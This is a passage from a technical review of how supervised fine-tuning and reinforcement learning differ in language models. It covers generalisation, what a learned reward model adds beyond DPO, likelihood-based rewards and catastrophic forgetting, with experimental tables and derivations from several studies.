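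Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason for the mixed results. In their theory, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. Suppose a model uses algebra 60% of the time on a new task, exhaustive search 30% and sorting 10%, but only sorting works. If search and sorting work best on the training problems, and equally well, RL removes algebra and keeps the other two in their original ratio, so sorting rises to 25%. If algebra and search work best on the training problems, sorting falls to zero. SFT on solutions that all use algebra would eliminate search and sorting, even if both work on the training problems.

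On this account, the same training can help one model and hurt another because they began with different preferences. The account could also explain why SFT hurt Gemma more, since the demonstrations came from a larger model in the Qwen family. The theory assumes a simple model with fixed internal features, so the experiments are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

### What causes the better transfer

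At least four things could explain RL's advantage: the reward, training on the model's own outputs, the variety of the training data, and the SFT done before RL. Most comparisons change several of these at once.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, RL and SFT | Signal, source of the answers, feedback between attempts | Starting model, computation |
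| Chu and colleagues, one to ten attempts | Number of attempts with feedback | RL method, computation |
| Cheng and colleagues, RL and SFT | Signal, source of the answers, learning rate, amount of data | Base model, subject |
| Cheng and colleagues, with and without programming problems | Mix of problems | Base model, RL method, number of steps |
| *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* | Source of the demonstrations | SFT |
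| Wu and colleagues, SFT and DFT | Loss | Base model, demonstrations |

The comparison with programming problems comes closest to isolating the effect of the data. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics problems raised its score on ACPBench, which tests planning rather than programming, from 66.1% to 72.1%. On CodeContests, the added problems raised pass@1 from 25.8% to 31.6% but lowered pass@1024 from 63.7% to 60.5%. For example, the base model had solved one problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. After training with the programming problems, the model never solved it because all its programs were too slow.

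Better demonstrations can close much of the gap in generalisation between SFT and RL. How well the SFT runs in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* generalised depended heavily on which model had written the demonstrations, so the SFT loss can't be the only cause of the gap.

Varied prompts are another possible remedy. In Chu's card game, every SFT example used the same card values, so the model could learn to copy the answers without using the rule in the prompt. If the examples mixed several rules, training would penalise a model that ignored the prompt, because its answers would often be wrong. Training one model with SFT and another with RL on these mixed rules, then testing both on a new rule, would show how much of the reported difference came from the narrow training set. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats this as a data problem, and proposes filtering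 the SFT examples used to train models that process images.

Changing the loss is a third approach. DFT outperformed ordinary SFT on mathematics tests after mathematics training, which is little evidence of transfer to other subjects. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) attributes RL's better generalisation mainly to on-policy data. It combines a modified loss with a technique that rewrites the training answers to resemble the model's own. The resulting models generalised about as well as those trained with DPO and SimPO, a similar method. DPO and SimPO don't normally use answers the model generates during training, so this result doesn't show that the approach matches RL.

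None of these comparisons separates the effect of the reward from the effect of where the answers come from. Researchers could separate them by training three copies of a model on the same prompts. One would learn by SFT from another model's correct answers, one by SFT from its own correct answers, regenerated as it improves, and one by RL from all its own answers, right and wrong. If the second copy did as well as the third on changed tasks, training on its own outputs would explain RL's advantage. If it did no better than the first, the penalties for wrong answers would be the likelier cause. Repeating the experiment with one rule and with many, and with and without SFT beforehand, would test the other two explanations.

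## What a learned reward adds when it comes from the same data

In the mathematics and card-game experiments, RL used information that SFT lacked, because a verifier checked whether each answer was right. For a task such as summarising a post, developers usually have only people's opinions. They collect pairs of answers, ask raters which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict the raters' choices. RL then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

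Training the language model directly on the same preference pairs would be simpler, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model first and then using RL usually works better. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from. The answers sampled during RL add no human judgements either, since the reward model scores them.

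### Two ways to use the same pairs

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score for the whole answer. Training then makes the raters' choices as probable as possible.

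DPO is the direct alternative. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that would make a policy $\pi^*$ the best one:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. DPO treats the remaining term as the reward and adjusts the language model's own weights to fit the chosen answers $y^+$ and rejected answers $y^-$:

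$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose raters in the prime number example prefer B to A 80% of the time, and $\beta=1$. A reward model learns to score B 1.39 points above A (the natural logarithm of 4). RL with the KL penalty then multiplies the odds of B against A by 4, from 0.6 to 2.4. DPO also has to multiply those odds by 4 to predict the raters' choices, so it ends at 2.4 too.

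### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that this agreement holds in general if reward models and policies can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model and DPO then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they learn the same reward. RL then finds the policy with the smallest reverse KL to $\pi_0e^{r/\beta}/Z$. DPO's policy already is that distribution, so RL returns the same policy, regardless of the number and variety of the pairs.

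Several of the proof's assumptions may fail in practice:

- The reward model and the policy may differ in which reward functions they can express.
- The network may be unable to represent the best policy for the pairs.
- Training may stop short of the optimum.
- Many solutions may fit a finite set of pairs equally well. Both routes have the same set of best solutions, but training may select different ones.

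In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens with unlimited data when one of the networks can't represent its target.

| | Policy can represent the ideal | Policy can't represent the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent people's preferences | Both methods reach the ideal | The two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better |
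| Reward model can't represent people's preferences | DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method, sometimes better | Either can win |

Their tests on a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights were consistent with this. The two-stage method did better when half the policy's layers were frozen, and an online version of DPO did better when the reward model was weak. But developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so a difference in size can't be the usual reason the two-stage method does better.

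### Tests on summarisation

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a public family of language models, to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 pairs. The experiment compared offline and online training, using DPO for both so that the algorithm was the same. The offline arm trained on the original pairs. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst.

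GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the online arm's summaries, even though both arms trained for the same number of steps. The gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points when the researchers used smaller shares of the data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

Two studies from 2024 explained this advantage differently. According to Swamy, Tang and colleagues rejected other explanations and credited the on-policy samples. Tajwar and colleagues argued that online training does better when the highest-reward answers lie outside the preference data, which assumes that reward models judge unfamiliar answers better than policies do. Swamy's team tested that assumption and three other explanations.

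| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the starting model | Use the same KL penalty in both arms | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make a good policy easier to compute | Nearly triple the online training set by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train everything on pairs written by the SFT model alone | Online training still improved the offline DPO model |
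| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | Compare a separate reward model with rewards implied by policies | The separate model was better, but on familiar answers too |

The test of closeness is weaker than it looks, because a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues implies that DPO's penalty can fail to restrain a policy on answers the data don't cover. Online training includes the policy's own answers, so the same penalty may work better in that setting. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between online and offline training, but point out that adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap.

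The test with pairs from the SFT model also somewhat supports the on-policy view. When online training started from that same model, it only matched offline DPO, but it helped when it started from the DPO-trained model, whose answers had changed. This result would be expected if fresh samples matter, because the offline pairs were already on-policy for the SFT model.

Swamy and colleagues object that sampling can't create information, and that a planner could in theory compute the best policy from the reward without sampling. This argument shows that sampling is unnecessary with unlimited computation, but every developer's computation is limited.

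The samples don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Swamy's online arm sampled its summaries only once, before training on them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO did much better with periodically renewed pairs than with a fixed set.

The gap may also shrink in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code and compared offline DPO with GRPO at picking the best of several programs. GRPO led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. But the training used a verifiable reward rather than a learned one, so the result doesn't isolate what a reward model adds beyond the data it was trained on.

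### Why judging might be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is simpler to learn than producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to learn that paths reaching the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to go from every cell.

DPO faces the harder problem even though it fits a reward, because it builds that reward from token probabilities. Each token's probability has to reflect how the answer is likely to end. In the formula Shi and colleagues use, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for token $a$ after text $s$ by $e^{q(s,a)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here

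$$q(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{endings}\sim\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Suppose a two-word answer gets a reward of 1 if the words match, with $\beta=1$. The starting model repeats its first word 90% of the time after X and 10% of the time after Y. A judge only has to learn that matching words are good. The policy also has to learn that $q$ is 0.93 for X and 0.16 for Y. Those values depend on both the rule and how often the starting model repeats its first word.

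When several rewards fit the pairs, neural networks tend to learn a simple one. RL then looks for the best policy for that reward, so the two-stage method in effect searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) concludes that the two-stage method therefore needs less data.

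To test this, the researchers first checked that judging summaries really was simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size. They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which takes almost no planning. Online training then improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most.
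- They replaced people's judgements with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference. A perfect judge has to know the reference, and a writer who knows it can simply copy it. Online training added nothing, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but each has another possible cause. A model writing a two-word summary has little chance to reach unfamiliar states through its own tokens, so on-policy data should also matter less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model learned from ranked summaries without seeing the references, so its rankings may have been too poor to help.

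Another of Swamy's results suggests that new samples and a better reward model both help. When a DPO-trained model generated new summaries, choosing among them with the model's own implied reward improved the win rate, and choosing with a separate reward model improved it more.

### Does a good judge have to be a good writer?

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that a policy's implied reward usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model, but they deny that the cause is the policy's need to also learn to write good answers. They prove that a policy's implied reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta=\beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a model with a one-in-a-billion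 chance of writing a correct answer could learn to score every correct answer above every wrong one and still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct one.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model couldn't write a single valid route, but on unseen graphs its implied reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

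Razin and colleagues instead blame the implied reward's dependence on exact wording. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases of those answers. The separate reward models ranked every pair correctly, while the implied rewards got about 2% right. But when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code, implied rewards did about as well as separate ones or better.

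This rules out the simplest version of Swamy's explanation, in which a policy can't judge well until it can write well. It leaves open the claim about data, because the proof shows that a policy with good judgement exists but not how many pairs it takes to find one. The limit of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ also applies to RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ when every correct answer scores exactly $\delta$ above every wrong one. As with a verifier, even a perfect judge helps little if the starting model almost never writes a good answer, unless the penalty is very weak.

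Shi and colleagues give some support to the claim about data. In a constructed two-token task, the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's rate is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. But achieving it requires a method that limits the number of features used, and such a method can be slow to compute. A faster method has a guaranteed rate of only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is larger than $d/n$ when there are enough pairs for DPO's limit to apply. In their GPT-2 experiments, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implied reward as the data became scarcer.

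A clearer test would vary the judge and the source of the answers separately. Copies of one DPO-trained model could train on either fresh answers or the original ones, with labels from either a separate reward model or the model's own implied reward. The difference in results between the two kinds of label would measure the value of a better judge, and the difference between fresh and original answers would measure the value of on-policy data.

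### Rewards built from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also supply a reward, so imitation and RL can overlap. SPIN (Chen et al., 2024) pairs each demonstration, as the preferred answer, with the model's own answer, as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of SPIN has the same average gradient as SFT. This version adds a term to SFT that pushes down the probability of every sampled answer equally, as RL would with a constant reward, and these pushes cancel out on average.

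Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, use a reference answer to train reasoning that the demonstration doesn't contain. The model writes its reasoning $z$, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to the reference answer $a^*$. This requires no verifier, and the model doesn't even have to write an answer. The gradient is

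$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The left-hand term is RL on the reasoning. The right-hand term is SFT on the reference answer, but the context includes reasoning the model wrote itself.

On mathematics problems with checkable answers, this reward matched or exceeded the success rates of a right-or-wrong reward, and the models gave the reference answers much higher probability. On long answers with no verifier, such as proofs, it only matched SFT. The models' reasoning became very short, so from then on training was close to ordinary SFT. Adding a length reward or a KL penalty preserved the reasoning but made the results worse.

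Using the probability of the reference answer as the reward, rather than its logarithm, failed on long answers. Suppose a model gives each token of a 100-token reference answer a probability of 0.5, and better reasoning would raise this to 0.6. The probability of the whole answer would rise from about $8\times10^{-31}$ to $7\times10^{-23}$, too small a change in reward for RL to use, while its logarithm would rise from about −69 to −51.

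The logarithm also changes how much weight each prompt gets. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, observe that RL on right-or-wrong outcomes doesn't maximise the likelihood of correct answers. Maximum likelihood drops the factor $p(x)$, the model's probability of solving prompt $x$, from the policy gradient, as SFT on fresh, filtered answers does. A prompt the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets 100 times the weight it has in RL. Some of the apparent difference between imitation and reward comes from how much weight hard prompts get.

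### When judging is as hard as producing

If Swamy's explanation is right, a learned reward should add little when a judge needs the same knowledge as a writer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that whether recalling a fact is such a task depends on how well the model knows it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it, and for most of them the gap closed with further training. A judge with the same knowledge as the writer would therefore help mainly while the model can recognise a fact but can't yet recall it.

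Such a judge could also reward outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. These tests used yes-or-no questions, not reward models trained on preferences, so they are indirect evidence about RL.

When judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, developers can probably train on the preference pairs directly and put the saved effort into getting new information, such as more human labels or a reliable source to check answers against. Swamy and colleagues expect the two-stage method to have a larger advantage on tasks that require long planning, such as agent tasks, but they tested it only on summarization.

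## Does training on its own outputs explain why a model forgets less?

A model that learns a new task can lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained on chemistry may then write worse code. Two research groups found at about the same time that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT. Both concluded that RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own outputs, which would strongly support the third view. A later paper disputes this and attributes much of the forgetting to the settings used for SFT.

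### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT runs trained on correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks for the language models and on opening and closing drawers for the robot.

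A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a comparison has to measure both retention and progress on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models, varying the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and, for SFT, the batch size (the number of examples used for each update). They compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. As the models improved on the new task, those trained with RL kept their old scores almost unchanged, while those trained with SFT lost old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

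To look for the cause, the researchers built a much smaller problem. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. It had first learned this task together with recognising items of clothing, and it then trained further on the digits alone. Its loss of accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. The best predictor was the average KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$ on the new task's prompts:

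$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

A curve based on this quantity alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network ($R^2=0.96$) and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, including SFT runs with two different sets of arbitrary labels.

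If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the model close. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each digit, the distribution over correct answers that was closest to the starting model's. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution led to less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from a model already trained by RL matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. In both cases the model trained on answers it had not generated, so on-policy data are only one way to keep a model close to its starting point.

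Another experiment, on the chemistry task, separated the source of the answers from the use of wrong answers as negative examples.

| | The model's own current answers | Fixed answers from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | SFT on fresh, filtered samples | Ordinary SFT |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

Models trained with the two methods that used their own answers forgot less and stayed closer to the starting model. Adding wrong answers made little difference.

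### The closest correct policy

Shenfeld and colleagues use a lemma about filtering to explain why RL moves a model only a small distance from where it started. If a model's wrong answers are discarded and its right answers keep their relative probabilities, the result is the always-right policy closest to the original. In the prime number example, the starting model gives the right answers B and C probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15. The table shows the KL divergence from several always-right policies to that model, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

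| Policy after training | B | C | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model with wrong answers removed | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 1.90 |

The proof takes one line. For any policy $q$ that gives only answers in the set $S$ of right ones,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S)$$

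The last term is $-\log 0.45$, or 0.80 nats, for every policy. The term before it is zero only when B stays twice as probable as C. SFT on a demonstrator who always writes C moves the model 1.90 nats. The additional 1.10 nats come from the demonstrator's preference for C over B, which has nothing to do with correctness.

The lemma puts the new policy first in the divergence, while the forgetting rule puts the starting model first. With the starting model first, the divergence is infinite for every policy in the table, because the starting model gives A a probability of one half and these policies give it zero. The mismatch weakens the argument only slightly. Among policies that are right 99% of the time, both divergences are smallest when B stays twice as probable as C, and in the digit experiment the lemma's version predicted forgetting almost as well as the forgetting rule's version ($R^2=0.93$).

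The paper also proves that policy gradient training converges to the closest correct policy, but under more idealised assumptions. The proof divides training into rounds. Each round removes the model's wrong answers and fits the model to the rest, either exactly or with errors that shrink quickly. The proof also assumes that the policies the model can represent form an exponential family, which Shenfeld and colleagues accept is not generally true of neural networks.

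A real policy gradient step moves the model only slightly before it samples again, and each step widens B's lead over C. If the model follows the average gradient in very small steps, B is 4.7 times as probable as C by the time the model is right 90% of the time. B eventually takes all the probability, so training ends 1.20 nats from the start instead of 0.80. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about their model of reasoning strategies, in which RL without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

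RL still ends much closer to the starting model than SFT on C does. But if the demonstrator had always written B, SFT and plain RL would have produced the same model. The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem, which is that RL favours correct answers to which the model already assigns high probability, while SFT moves the model toward the demonstrations, whether they are near the starting model or far from it.

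None of this explains why changing a model's answers to chemistry questions should affect its coding, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible mechanism in a simple classifier that chooses between two answers and can word each in several ways, such as "4" or "four". The teacher is always right but prefers certain wordings, more strongly for one answer than for the other. Under SFT, the classifier learns this preference and partly ties it to irrelevant features of the new task's prompts. The higher score for a favoured wording can then outweigh the evidence for the correct answer on a borderline prompt, even on the old task. RL rewards every correct wording equally, so a model that starts with no preference never acquires one. The proof shows only that SFT's error is above zero, so the error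 could be very small.

### A second comparison

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). After each run, they tested the model on the other two tasks, as well as a mathematics test and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. It includes both GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy gradient method. A negative loss means the score improved slightly.

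| Training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −0.8 |

Lai and colleagues (2025) had also found that RL forgets less, but they attributed this to GRPO's advantage estimate. Chen and colleagues reject that explanation because REINFORCE, which doesn't use this estimate, also forgot little. Their argument is convincing for MMLU but less so for the other two tasks. On Countdown, REINFORCE learned so little that it would be expected to forget little anyway. On IFEval, it gained about as much as GRPO but lost more than twice as much on other tasks, so the advantage estimate may help in some cases. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little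 difference except for Llama models on IFEval.

Chen and colleagues also found in a simulation that minimising the reverse KL, as KL-regularised RL does, can cause less forgetting than minimising the forward KL, as SFT does. One might expect the opposite, because minimising the reverse KL tends to make a model settle on one kind of answer, which could mean abandoning old abilities for the new task. The simulation used bell curves on a line, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. When the learner was a single curve, it did forget slightly more under the reverse KL, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.64 under the forward KL. When the learner had two curves, minimising the reverse KL moved the small one to the new task and left the large one almost unchanged, while under the forward KL the learner lost 0.12 of the overlap. *A Quantitative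 Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result, that minimising the reverse KL preserves the old ability's share of the probability, provided that the target still includes that ability.

In the two-curve simulation, SFT used a learning rate 15 times as high as RL did, which matters for the later dispute. At RL's learning rate, SFT failed to learn the new task. RL also began to forget when the new task was further from what the learner already did.

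### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on a model's own correct answers. When the answers all came from the starting model, forgetting was severe. When the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, training matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as the new tasks. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of on-policy data without generating new answers at every step.

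The first of these results is hard to reconcile with a simple KL explanation. Filtering the starting model's answers produces the distribution that is closest under the lemma, so SFT on those answers should barely change the model. Yet after this training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B had a KL divergence of 39.3 and had lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 4.1 and 0.3 after GRPO. The data contained at most five answers per prompt, so the model may have overfitted those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. Thinking Machines saw a similar problem when SFT on a model's own unfiltered answers worsened its instruction following.

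The KL rule also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 ($R^2$ = 0.27 for a linear fit). On MMLU, SFT on another model's answers produced a larger KL divergence in Llama 3.2 1B than SFT on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). The correlation may be weak partly because it pools tasks with answers of different lengths, and longer answers can accumulate more divergence.

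*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the rule on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another it often went with better retention of instruction following. Each correlation used only six trained models, so the results cast some doubt on the rule but don't refute it.

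### Lower learning rates and smaller batches

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that earlier comparisons used poor settings for SFT. Developers usually pick the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task, but settings with nearly the same score may damage other abilities by very different amounts.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. After SFT with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 64, the model scored 67.35% on the new task, but its average on six older abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, its tool-use score was 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and its average on the older abilities was 9.27 points higher.

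They then repeated four of Chen's comparisons. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower rate and smaller batches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
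| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, where Chen's SFT had forgotten most, the new settings removed the whole gap. In the other rows, they removed most of SFT's losses but left GRPO with some advantage. GRPO gained more at similar retention on IFEval with the 8B model, and it was better on both measures on MMLU with the 1B model. The comparison may still be biased toward SFT, because Joshi and colleagues looked for SFT settings that retained more but ran GRPO with only one configuration per task.

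Chen and colleagues had already tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the starting model's own answers. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, from 128 examples to 16. This gives eight times as many updates per pass, so the model can still learn the task through many small steps.

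The learning rate of the original SFT is uncertain. Chen's paper gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for its 8B models, while Joshi and colleagues took $5\times10^{-5}$ from the training script released with it. If the paper is right, the original SFT already used a lower rate than the one used as a remedy in the table's first row. The script's rate is more likely to be correct, because the rerun's loss of 33.0 points is close to the published 38.5.

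The conflict with *RL's Razor* is harder to resolve, because that study varied the same settings. Its SFT runs included a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 16, and SFT still forgot more than RL. Its follow-up on chemistry found heavy forgetting at high accuracy in 3B, 7B and 14B models. When Joshi and colleagues trained the 7B model on the same chemistry dataset, it gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 elsewhere. But they didn't rerun the RL comparison from *RL's Razor*, and the two studies tested different sets of older abilities. Neither Shenfeld's group nor Chen's appears to have published a reply.

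### SFT against self-distillation

Joshi and colleagues made their most thorough comparison between SFT and SDFT. In SDFT, the student writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has read the demonstration. Both methods used the same demonstrations and the same range of learning rates and batch sizes, but SDFT had one more setting to tune. Joshi and colleagues chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine groups of older abilities.

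| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT and SFT were close on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. With losses elsewhere limited to 3 points, SDFT could gain 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT only 7.3. These results suggest that the on-policy method helps most when a task is hard to learn without large changes to the model, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

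SDFT was also less sensitive to its settings than SFT. As the learning rate rose, its forgetting grew more gradually from mild to catastrophic, and it forgot less than SFT at the highest rates. This is a practical advantage because a developer can't test every ability a model has. However, SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train, and it still needs some tuning for retention. On the bar exam, choosing its settings by the new task alone gained 0.1 points on that task but lost 3.1 points elsewhere.

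Tuning for retention may not take much compute. Joshi and colleagues found that using only tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same settings as using all nine tests. A simple search that started with small batches needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21 and found the best settings on two of the three tasks.

In their results at the highest learning rate, scores on tests that require a written answer, such as code or instruction following, fell by about 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at writing answers in a usable form. In Chen's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test dropped from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on the arithmetic game, which also looks more like a model stuck in one format than a complete loss of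 knowledge.

### Evidence from other methods

Distillation allows a more direct test, because the teacher can score text written by the student or text from another source. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy distillation with the same KL objective and learning rate. The off-policy version forgot less in nearly every comparison, the opposite of what we would expect if on-policy text prevented forgetting. The learning rate had a larger effect than the source of the text. With the forward KL, a low learning rate preserved old abilities and still gave top performance on the new task. These results are strong evidence against the idea that on-policy text generally protects against forgetting, but they come from training on a teacher's signal, and it remains open whether the same holds for training on a reward.

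Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, also point to the size of the updates. In their experiments, SFT changed the weights far more than RL in every layer, and they suggest that RL might overwrite what SFT had taught if its updates were larger than SFT's. But size alone was a poor predictor of forgetting in the digit experiment, and Joshi and colleagues found no clear difference in the size of weight changes between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't.

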